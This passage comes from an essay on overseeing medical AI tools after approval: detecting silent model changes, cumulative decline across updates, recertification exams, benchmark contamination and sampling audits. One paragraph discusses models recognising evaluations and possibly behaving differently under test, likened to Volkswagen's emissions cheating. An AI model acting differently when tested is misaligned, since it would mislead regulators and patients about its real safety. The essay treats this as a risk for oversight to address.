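Nightly testing is inexpensive if grading is automatic, but one night's results can't reliably distinguish a worse model from chance. Suppose the medication tool answers the same 200 questions every night and its true rate of serious errors is 2%, an average of four errors a night. An alarm set to sound at eight errors has about a 5% chance of going off by luck each night, or about eighteen false alarms a year. If the supplier's new model doubled the error rate to 4%, the alarm would have only a 55% chance of sounding that night. Raising the threshold to eleven errors cuts the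 false alarms to about one a year, but it also cuts the chance of catching the doubled rate on a given night to 18%. Further nights help only if the errors fall on different questions each time, because a model that always fails on the same seven questions will never set off the alarm.

### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Counting errors ignores most of the information in a model's answers, because a new model usually changes thousands of answers that remain correct. Several statistical tests therefore look for any change in the answers, whether or not it affects correctness.

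Interest in the problem grew after Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The second drop is weak evidence of a decline in programming skill, but a product that fed the code straight into another system would still have broken.

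*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) explains why comparing one answer to the same question from before and after a suspected change is a poor way to detect the change. Each answer is a single draw from a distribution, so two answers can differ when nothing has changed. Suppose the medication tool tells a patient with a certain symptom to call a doctor in 90% of attempts, and a new model does so in only 70%. One answer from each version will disagree 34% of the time, but two answers from the old version would disagree 18% of the time, so a single disagreement is very weak evidence of a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% false alarm rate, the maker would need about 62 answers from each version.

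That paper deals with changes to the input, but the same reasoning applies to changes of model, and its solution is to compare whole distributions. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this for models behind an interface. The tester collects a set of answers *X* from the reference model and a set *Y* from the model now in service, and chooses a function *k* that scores how similar two pieces of text are. The distance between the two distributions is then

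MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

where E stands for the average, *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the reference model, and *y* and *y*′ are two from the current one. If the models are the same, answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. In the example above, let *k* be 1 if two answers give the same advice and 0 otherwise. The distance is then (0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.08. To find out whether a distance of that size could be luck, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it. A real distance larger than 95% of the shuffled ones counts as evidence of a change.

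With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them gave outputs that didn't match the weights Meta had released. They could make this comparison because the weights were public. The maker of a device built on a closed model has no public weights to compare against, so it must save a large set of answers while the approved version is still running. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a simpler test that compares linguistic features of earlier and later outputs, without judging whether any answer is correct.

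The newest method needs only a few words of output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts where two or more words are tied as the most likely next word. The tester sets the model's randomness to its minimum, which leaves only the tied words possible, all equally likely. A small change in the model's parameters is enough to break the tie. If a word appears in only one of the two sets of answers, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

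Suppose a model is equally likely to answer with either of two words, and the tester collects ten answers before and ten after. If nothing has changed, there is about a 0.4% chance that one set will lack a word that the other contains. If the model now always gives the same word, the test will almost certainly detect the change. Collecting twenty one-word answers costs far less than collecting 200 medical replies, and the false alarm rate is lower.

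The test is so sensitive that it can flag harmless changes. A supplier that moves the model to different chips might break a tie without affecting any medical advice, and the test can't distinguish this from a dangerous change. The test can also miss a dangerous change, since a supplier could add an instruction that affects only conversations about medicines and doesn't affect the tied words. A sensible arrangement would be to run the cheap test every night and the full safety test whenever the cheap one detects a change. The full test would also run on a schedule in case the cheap one misses something.

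### How acceptable updates add up

Even if the maker detects and tests every change, the tool can get steadily worse when the regulator compares each version only with the one before, because each loss can be well inside the allowed margin. If the margin is one percentage point and each of ten updates raises the true rate of serious errors by 0.4 points, every update is within the margin, but the rate rises by four points in total.

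| Version | True error rate | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Update 2 | 2.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Update 3 | 3.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Update 10 | 6.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

Even if every update stays within its allowed margin, the last version can make three times as many serious errors as the original. Drug researchers call a similar decline bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before it.

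Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea to AI updates. Let *m*(*f*) be the performance of version *f* on some measure and ε the margin. They call a new version *f*′ acceptable if

*m*(*f*′) ≥ *m*(*f*) − ε on every measure, and *m*(*f*′) > *m*(*f*) on at least one.

This definition helps explain why a well-meaning company would release ten bad updates in a row. Each might make the tool better at spotting dangerous combinations but slightly worse at calculating doses. Companies can also have worse motives. Feng and colleagues point out that drug and device companies have changed products to extend patents or to make the products harder for competitors to match.

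They describe two simple approval policies. Under "Reset", each candidate must be acceptable compared with the version now in use, which produces the results in the table above. Under "Baseline", each candidate must be acceptable compared with the original, so the third update would fail and the true error rate would stop at 2.8%. But Baseline doesn't protect improvements. If an early update cut the error rate to 1%, a later one could raise it back to 2.9%. The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the original and the last one addresses most of these problems.

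Neither policy limits the errors that accumulate from repeated testing. A test with a 5% error limit lets through up to one in twenty updates that are right at the margin, and software updates are easy to produce. A maker that submitted twenty such updates would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep regularly occurred under policies that did not guarantee a limit on the overall error rate.

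Their remedy is to treat the permitted error as a limited allowance. Each test uses up part of it, a successful update can restore some, and each candidate must be compared with several earlier versions. In the simulations, this controlled bio-creep and still let most good updates through. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantee holds only if the patient population stays the same, which in medicine it usually doesn't.

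Comparing an update with the original takes many more graded replies when the update has used up most of the margin. The maker would need about 8,700 graded replies from each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the second update, at 2.8%, is within one point of the first. Showing that it is within one point of the original would take about 72,000, because only 0.2 points of the margin are left. An update that kept the error rate at 2% would need about 2,400. The burden therefore falls mainly on makers whose products are getting worse, which seems fair. Splitting a 5% error budget equally over ten updates would nearly double all these figures.

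The original version also has to remain available for comparison. If the supplier has retired the model behind it, the maker has only its old answers, which may address questions patients no longer ask and follow guidelines that have since changed. A fixed ceiling, such as 3%, does not require running the old version, but it works only if reviewers remain as strict as they were at the start.

US law partly guards against a gradual decline in performance from one device to the next. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes made under its change control plan. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later submission, that version can serve as the comparison. The medication tool's maker could in principle let the error rate rise to 2.8%, get that version cleared, and measure the next margin from 2.8%.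 FDA reviewers would see the current performance each time, so this couldn't happen unnoticed, but they would have to look back past the latest clearance to see the whole decline.

### The European rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned from unplanned changes. It requires a new conformity assessment (the check a product must pass before it can be sold) after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the product's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

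This resembles the American plan, but the EU rule is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes in advance. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applies to the same products and has its own rules on significant changes. The definition is hard to apply when a supplier replaces the foundation model a device uses. The device maker didn't plan the change, so whether it counts as substantial depends on whether it affects compliance, and the maker can't know that without testing the device again.

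The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving this date to August 2028. The Commission has also proposed adding change control plans to the device regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that such plans would help only with changes a maker can foresee, which often excludes the most innovative products. It adds that makers often keep their models static once they are on the market because of the cost of a new assessment.

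### Forbidding adaptation

A regulator could go further and require models to stay static. The EU's draft Annex 22, which the Commission put out for comment in July 2025, would do this for medicine manufacturing. The annex would add to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It covers software used in factories, for example to inspect vials for cracks, so it would not apply to the medication tool.

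For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It also states that generative AI and large language models should not be used for these purposes. A manufacturer could use them for less critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. Even a static model would be subject to change control, so the manufacturer would have to consider whether to retest it after any change to the model or the process around it.

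Such a ban is appealing because test results continue to apply to the model in use. It also removes the hardest statistical problem in this area, because a model that never changes can't creep. But requiring identical outputs doesn't make a model accurate. A language model set up like the one on Suzuki's dedicated machine would meet that requirement, but the draft separately excludes language models.

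A static model also can't adjust when patients or treatments change, so its accuracy gradually declines. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* gives this as the main argument for adaptive devices. It is less of a concern in a factory, where the manufacturer controls the lighting, the camera and the vials, than in a clinic, where nobody controls which patients come in.

US practice is closer to a ban on changes than the FDA's guidance suggests. Devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI. The FDA will nevertheless consider plans in which software applies updates automatically, and it advises makers to limit how far these updates can go. A complete ban would do harm if it stopped the maker of the medication tool from correcting a dangerous answer. A narrower rule could allow corrections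 but require the maker to test the whole tool before any new version reaches patients. The maker would then have to use a fixed version of the foundation model, and withdraw the tool if the supplier retired that version before a tested replacement was ready.

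## Recertification by repeated testing

Recertification, which the FDA calls re-benchmarking, repeats the authorisation tests at intervals as well as after a change. It is meant to cover tools that their makers leave alone while medicine changes, and changes that the makers never noticed. A rule that only requires a test before every new version misses both. Recertification is part of what the agency's August 2026 discussion paper calls a competency-based approach, which borrows from the way doctors qualify and keep their licences.

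### What the FDA would test

The approach begins with benchmarking, or running the finished device through large sets of test cases without involving patients. Like the questions in a doctor's exams, the cases are only a sample of what may come up. Innolitics lists the ten test elements the agency proposes, and which ones are used would depend on the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
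|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How soon the device escalates as a conversation becomes more worrying, and whether it reassures or alarms too much |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual wandering off topic, without refusing proper questions |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence where the evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
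| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain and kind wording that doesn't pressure patients or invite blind trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Stable results across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
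| Generalisability | Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and reading levels |
| Agents | Acting safely | Noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

The last element applies only to agents, meaning devices that plan and carry out several steps themselves.

According to Hall Render, the device maker would set the scope, methods, scoring rubrics and acceptance criteria, and choose the expert graders, before testing begins. The graders would have to be independent of the maker and the foundation model's developer. WSGR adds that the FDA is asking whether outside organisations could hold the test questions, run parts of the assessment or supply the graders. The agency's existing scheme for accrediting device-testing laboratories could serve as a template.

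Because benchmarks can't show how real users will interact with a device, the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation before authorisation. This could range from running the device on past patients' messages to a prospective trial. Shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases without influencing care, falls in between. The retest that WSGR describes repeats only the benchmarking. Unless clinicians also review real cases, a tool could therefore keep passing for years while its clinical evidence still came from its first version.

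### How the first results become the baseline

The scores at authorisation serve as the baseline, and a modified device would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". Suppose the medication tool gets 94% of dose calculations right at authorisation and the regulator sets the pass mark at 92%. If the tool scores 90% a year later, it fails on dose calculation, even if its communication has improved.

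Repeating an identical test can reveal a hidden change in a locked model, but not that its advice has become outdated. The model gives much the same answers to the same questions, so it will get much the same score however far medicine has moved on. To catch outdated advice, someone has to revise the questions and the answer key, and the new score is then no longer strictly comparable with the old one. It would help to report scores on the unchanged and revised questions separately, since the first would show whether the model had changed and the second whether it had kept up with medicine.

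The right interval between tests depends on how many patients a fault could affect before the next test. Suppose a fault adds one percentage point to the medication tool's rate of serious errors, and appears at a random moment between two tests. On average, it will last for half the interval. At a million replies a month, it would cause about 60,000 extra serious errors with annual testing, 15,000 with quarterly testing and 5,000 with monthly testing, even if the test always catches the fault.

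### Proposals to license AI like a doctor

The idea of treating medical AI like a trainee doctor is older than the FDA's paper. David Blumenthal, a health policy scholar, and Bakul Patel of Google had already suggested that generative tools be trained, tested, licensed and supervised much as clinicians are, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) discussed the same idea in the *Lancet*, in *A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems*.

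Patel and Blumenthal returned to recertification in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) summarises their plan. A tool would take traditional certification exams, work under expert clinicians as in a residency, and recertify over time. Either the FDA or a new public-private board could certify tools, and the board would be able to withdraw a certificate. Patel and Blumenthal call the plan "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" and would treat generative AI as a new form of intelligence, not a traditional device. Patel's employer sells generative AI models and would presumably welcome an alternative to device regulation, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

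*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* in April 2026, proposes a more specific plan. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence would cover a defined job in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps without prescribing, and would need renewal every one or two years.

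A proposal by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, gives the clearest account of what should follow a failure. Developers would retest their models on updated benchmarks every year and report clinical results to a licensing board. The board could put a model on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence, and it would publish a database of the models it had acted against. A hospital could also switch off a model that missed the hospital's local targets. Penn LDI reproduces the proposal's main table.

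These graded penalties are useful because revocation may be hard to carry out. If the clinic in Bergman's example has no doctors left, withdrawing its AI could leave patients with nobody to treat them, and a board would be tempted to overlook a narrow failure. A board might also lack the votes to tighten its standards after bad results. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would create a licensing board but require a two-thirds majority for any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do.

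### What recertification has done for doctors

The comparison with doctors is reassuring only if recertification keeps doctors competent. A change in American rules allows a fairly good test. Until 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) issued certificates for life. Doctors certified after that had to recertify every ten years, but the earlier certificates remained valid for life.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared Medicare patients of internists on either side of the cutoff. The requirement did not reduce hospital stays that good outpatient care can prevent, although costs grew more slowly. In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues made a similar comparison at four veterans' hospitals. MDedge reported that they found no significant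 difference across 68,213 patients and ten measures of primary care.

Some studies are more favourable. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* looked at 1,260 internists twenty years after they first certified and found that those who had kept up their certification did better on some measures of care. But conscientious doctors are probably more likely both to recertify and to order the right tests, so the exam may not have caused the difference. The commentary *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked recertification to better outcomes, three linked it to worse outcomes and 14 found no link. Those studies were too weak to support a firm conclusion.

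There is better evidence that exam scores themselves predict patient outcomes. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, linked the results of nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors to half a million hospital stays. Patients of doctors who scored higher on their first certification exam had fewer deaths and readmissions. Ratings from the doctors' residency supervisors did not predict outcomes, which is a problem for licensing proposals that rely on a supervised period. ABIM, which sells the exam, describes "a straight line" from good scores to good outcomes in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), but an observational study can't support a claim that strong.

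*Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019) studied 1,301 internists who took the recertification exam. Better-organised practices provided better care only if the doctor had scored well. This finding fits the FDA's preference for testing the whole device, since good supporting systems didn't make up for a weak component.

Even the favourable results may not carry over to AI. Recertification can improve doctors because they study for it, but a locked model learns nothing from taking an exam. Any benefit would have to come from catching bad tools or from makers working harder because they fear failure. An exam score may also be less informative about a model than about a doctor. Rittenberg (2025), in an editorial on the Bressman proposal, compares the errors of generative models with human gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement, but the resemblance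 is only partial. A doctor who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can almost certainly also notice that a message is about a child, whereas a language model that can do one may fail at the other.

A faulty model also puts more patients at risk than a doctor whose knowledge has faded, because it gives the same bad advice at every site that uses it. A ten-year interval is tolerable for doctors because they change slowly, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the existing certificate then covers a version that is no longer in use.

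A single exam covers every identical copy of an AI tool, and testers can repeat it every week without interrupting patient care. Even for human doctors, US specialty boards have moved towards more frequent assessment. ABMS (2024), the umbrella body for those boards, now calls the process continuing certification, and many boards offer short sets of questions through the year in place of one large exam. For AI, the cost of writing good questions and grading the answers carefully limits how often the exam can be repeated.

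### Why a pass can mislead

The FDA names contamination as a problem with public benchmarks. Foundation models learn from huge collections of text, and if these include the benchmark questions, a model may recall the answers without being able to solve similar problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by writing new problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

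Contamination is particularly harmful in a repeated exam because it can hide a decline. Let *a* be the tool's true accuracy and *c* the share of questions that have leaked, and assume that the model always answers leaked questions correctly. Then

observed score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

Suppose the tool scored 90% at authorisation, before any leak, and its true accuracy has since fallen to 85%. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and the tool answers all of those correctly, it scores 88%. If a third have leaked, it scores 90% and the exam no longer shows the decline. The risk grows with each new foundation model, because its developer gathered the training data later, when more of the exam may have been online.

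An exam can also become too easy. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 39 benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview reached 96% on a test built from medical licensing questions. If the pass mark were 75%, such a model could decline to 80% and still pass while making five times as many mistakes. A pass mark set at the human median, as Bergman proposes, has the same problem if models already score far above it. Such a pass mark would keep out very poor models, but to detect deterioration, a regulator would need harder questions or a threshold close to the tool's own baseline.

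High exam scores are also weak evidence of how a tool performs with patients. Exams usually score questions one at a time, but treating a patient involves a series of decisions in which errors accumulate. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* therefore scores whole cases as well as single questions.

Patients also complicate testing because they decide what to tell the tool. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. The language models, given the descriptions directly, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Today's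 models are much stronger than the ones in this trial and may ask better questions. But the models' score when tested alone, though accurate, was almost useless for predicting how well people would do with them, and a stronger model would not necessarily close that gap.

In *Passing is not entrusting*, Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) argue that, for intensive care doctors, answering an exam question correctly is different from exercising clinical judgement under professional responsibility. They add that language models' exam results have made this difference harder to ignore.

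A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Exam questions tend to be tidier and more complete than real messages, which have typing errors and missing details. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently. If it does, it need not be deceiving anyone, since training may have made it more careful with exam-like text. Regulators have faced a deliberate version of this problem with Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

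### Choosing a winner on the same exam

Taking the same exam many times produces a misleading score even if no question leaks. Suppose the medication tool's maker builds 20 versions, all equally good, with a true score of 80%. It runs them all on one 500-question exam and submits the version that does best. Chance spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

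The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring version's expected score is therefore 80% + 1.87 × 1.8 ≈ 83.3%, about three points too high. If the pass mark were 82%, a single version would have a 14% chance of passing, but at least one of the 20 would pass about 95% of the time.

The inflated score then becomes the baseline. If next year's exam has new questions, the winner will probably score about 80% and seem to have lost three points, although it hasn't changed. If it reuses the old questions, a stable model will mostly repeat its lucky answers, and the inflated score can last for years.

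The example assumes independent scores, which makes the excess larger than in most real cases. Versions of one tool tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 1.7 points. On the other hand, a maker that sees which questions its tool got wrong can go beyond choosing the version with the best score and write a prompt that fixes those questions but helps with nothing else.

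In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of public image-recognition tests that researchers had tuned models on for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version of the best-known test, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that years of reuse had caused the drop. This suggests that honest reuse does less damage than the theory allows. The result is less encouraging for replacement exams, because even a careful attempt to copy the original test led to much lower scores.

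### Secret questions, fewer attempts and local tests

To keep the questions from leaking, an outside organisation could hold the exam, as the FDA suggests, and run it without showing it to the maker. Secrecy is harder to maintain with a rented model, because every test sends the questions to the supplier's servers. The examiner would need a contract that stops the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them, and a way to check that the supplier complies. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the answer key.

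Rotating the questions limits the damage from a leak but makes changes harder to measure. If a tool's true score stays at 80% and it takes a different 500-question exam each year, luck alone can move its score by about five points in either direction from one year to the next (the 95% range). Repeating the same questions is more precise. If 4% of the answers change from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, the range is about 2.5 points. Exam boards for humans often reuse some old questions in each new exam to compare its difficulty with the last one, but those shared questions are also the most likely to leak.

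Limiting reuse of the exam is cheaper. The maker could use its own questions to choose among versions of the model, then submit only the chosen version to the official exam, once. The examiner could also report only a pass or a fail, which gives the maker much less information for tuning the model to the exam than a score for every question would. But honest makers would then learn little about what went wrong. As a compromise, the examiner could describe the type of failure, such as errors in children's doses, without revealing the questions.

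None of these measures shows whether a tool works in a particular hospital. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which many American hospitals used to identify patients with a dangerous reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At a threshold within the developer's recommended range, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The model was a conventional risk score, but relying on a vendor's results is risky for generative tools too.

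*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a *JAMA* viewpoint, lists tests on local data and regular bias audits among its recommendations for hospitals. Repeating such tests at every hospital would take a lot of clinician time. If 1,000 hospitals each had a clinician grade 500 replies at five minutes apiece, one round would take about 42,000 hours. With a 5% false alarm rate, a sound tool would fail at about 50 hospitals. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to focus post-deployment checks on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

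Hospitals could reduce the burden of repeated testing by sharing the work. Bressman and colleagues suggest that selected health systems with AI expertise could run supervised pilots, and the same centres could perhaps handle the detailed retests. Other hospitals would then run a shorter test on what differs locally, such as their patients' languages or the layout of their records. But the selected centres would probably be large and well staffed, and a tool may do worst in small hospitals with fewer staff.

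### Certificates that expire

Clearance through the FDA's 510(k) route has no expiry date, but a certificate under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation lasts at most five years. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body can renew it for up to five more years after a new assessment, and audits the maker at least once a year between assessments.

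At renewal, the notified body reviews changes to the device, experience since its release, and updated evidence on risks and clinical performance. The regulation does not require the maker to repeat every original test. A notified body could ask for new results, but renewal of a generative AI device would not necessarily involve anything like the FDA's ten elements.

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the maker, because permission to sell ends unless the maker earns it again. This works only if there are enough assessors. When the regulation replaced older device laws, notified bodies could not process all the applications in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, to avoid shortages. A regulator that required annual AI exams without enough examiners would also have to choose between extending certificates and removing useful products.

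In December 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing the five-year limit on certificates. Notified bodies would instead conduct periodic reviews, at intervals that depend on a device's risk. The change requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It would save makers the cost of renewal, but a certificate would stay in force until a notified body found a reason to act against it. For generative AI, the five-year limit offers little protection. A tool whose supplier replaces the foundation model twice a year could go through ten models before its certificate expired, so assessing each replacement matters far more than the renewal date.

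## Sampling audits of real outputs

A recertification exam tests a tool on questions written in advance, so a good score doesn't show how well the tool answers actual patients. In a sampling audit, clinicians review a sample of the tool's real outputs to estimate the error rate across all of them. The FDA calls its version sample-based clinician review. Craven reports that the agency's outside advisers had proposed similar checks in November 2024: random sampling, periodic review of chat transcripts and audits at individual institutions.

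### From the log to the grades

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the medication tool kept its rate of serious errors under the 3% ceiling from January to March 2027. The auditor starts with a complete list of the tool's replies from those months, about three million. The list should include replies in every language and replies from conversations that patients abandoned. If the maker's log omits conversations that ended in a crash, even a huge sample from it will miss any errors in them.

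The auditor can sample single replies or whole conversations. Conversations give reviewers more context, but the replies in one conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If the tool misunderstands which drug a patient takes, everything it writes afterwards may be wrong. With *n* replies in total, *m* replies per conversation and a correlation ρ between them,

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

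For example, 400 conversations of four replies each contain 1,600 replies. If ρ is 0.3, they are worth only about 840 independent ones.

Someone other than the maker should draw the sample at random after the period being audited has ended. Otherwise the maker could pick easy cases, or take extra care with the ones it knew reviewers would see.

Before the review, the auditor removes patients' names and anything that would reveal the date or the tool's version. The auditor must keep each patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, because a safe dose depends on them. Mixing in some replies from the original authorisation audit also helps. If the new panel finds more errors in those replies than the first panel did, the reviewers have become stricter.

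Reviewers then grade each reply with a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the medication tool, they might check whether the reply gave the right dose, missed a dangerous drug combination or failed to send a patient to hospital in an emergency, and how badly it could hurt a patient who followed it. Two clinicians grade each reply separately, and a third settles any disagreement. Both need to grade every reply, because a second review of only the replies the first clinician marked as errors could only lower the error count.

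### How many replies to check

Suppose reviewers find four serious errors in 200 replies. The estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 5%, so the audit can't rule out a breach of the 3% ceiling.

To find out how many replies would be enough, let *p*₀ be the ceiling and *p*₁ the tool's true error rate. The number of reviews needed is approximately

*n* = [*z*ₐ√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*ᵦ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

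Setting *z*ₐ to 1.645 gives a tool exactly at the ceiling a 5% chance of passing. Setting *z*ᵦ to 0.842 gives a tool with the lower rate *p*₁ an 80% chance of passing. For a ceiling of 3% and a true rate of 2%,

*n* = (1.645 × 0.1706 + 0.842 × 0.14)² / 0.01² ≈ 1,590

The gap between the true rate and the ceiling has the most influence on the answer:

| True rate of serious errors | Reviews needed to show it is below 3% |
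|---|---|
| 1% | about 330 |
| 2% | about 1,590 |
| 2.5% | about 6,800 |

The number of reviews needed hardly depends on how many replies the tool sends, unless it sends few. The medication tool needs 1,590 reviews, or about one for every 1,900 replies. A tool that sent only 6,000 replies in the quarter would still need about 1,260.

The regulator should set the decision rule before grading starts. With 1,590 reviews, 36 or fewer serious errors would show that the rate is below 3%, and 60 or more would show that it is above. A count in between would show neither, so the rule also has to cover that case, perhaps by requiring a larger sample or limiting the tool to simpler questions in the meantime.

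For errors that could kill someone, a 3% ceiling is far too high, and reviewers may not find any at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies are all free of such errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

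Under the rule of three, reviewers would need to find no fatal errors in about 30,000 replies to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. One error would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,300. Even a tool that met the target could send 100 replies with fatal errors a month.

### Why complaints don't give an error rate

Reviewers find errors much faster by following up complaints than by random sampling, but they can infer almost nothing about the overall error rate from complaints. Suppose patients send the maker 200 complaints in a month, and reviewers confirm a serious error in 120 of them. If 2% of the tool's million replies that month contained a serious error, there were 20,000 such errors, and patients reported fewer than one in a hundred. Patients can complain only about errors they notice, and a dose that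 is slightly too high is easy to miss. A news story about the tool could also double the number of complaints even if its replies stayed the same.

To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to know each reply's chance of entering the sample. Let π be that chance for a given reply, and let *y* be 1 if the reply contains a serious error and 0 if it doesn't. With *N* replies in total,

estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *y*/π

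where the sum runs over the replies in the sample. A reply with a 1 in 20 chance of selection stands for 20 replies. With complaints, nobody knows π. For an error that no patient would ever report, π is zero, and no weighting can make up for its absence.

Auditors can still make use of suspicious cases if they sample from the rest as well. Suppose software flags 10,000 of a month's million replies, and the auditor draws 500 at random from each group:

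| | All replies | Reviewed | Serious errors found | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 500 | 9 | 1,980 | 17,820 |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is 1.9%. Pooling the reviews without weighting them gives 59 errors in 1,000, or 5.9%, which would look like a clear breach of the ceiling. An audit of flagged replies alone would have missed about 95% of the errors.

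Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also think that user complaints and sentinel events (unexpected cases of serious harm) are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI in health. They compare proactive monitoring with hospitals' routine evaluation of their clinicians.

### Checking risky replies more often

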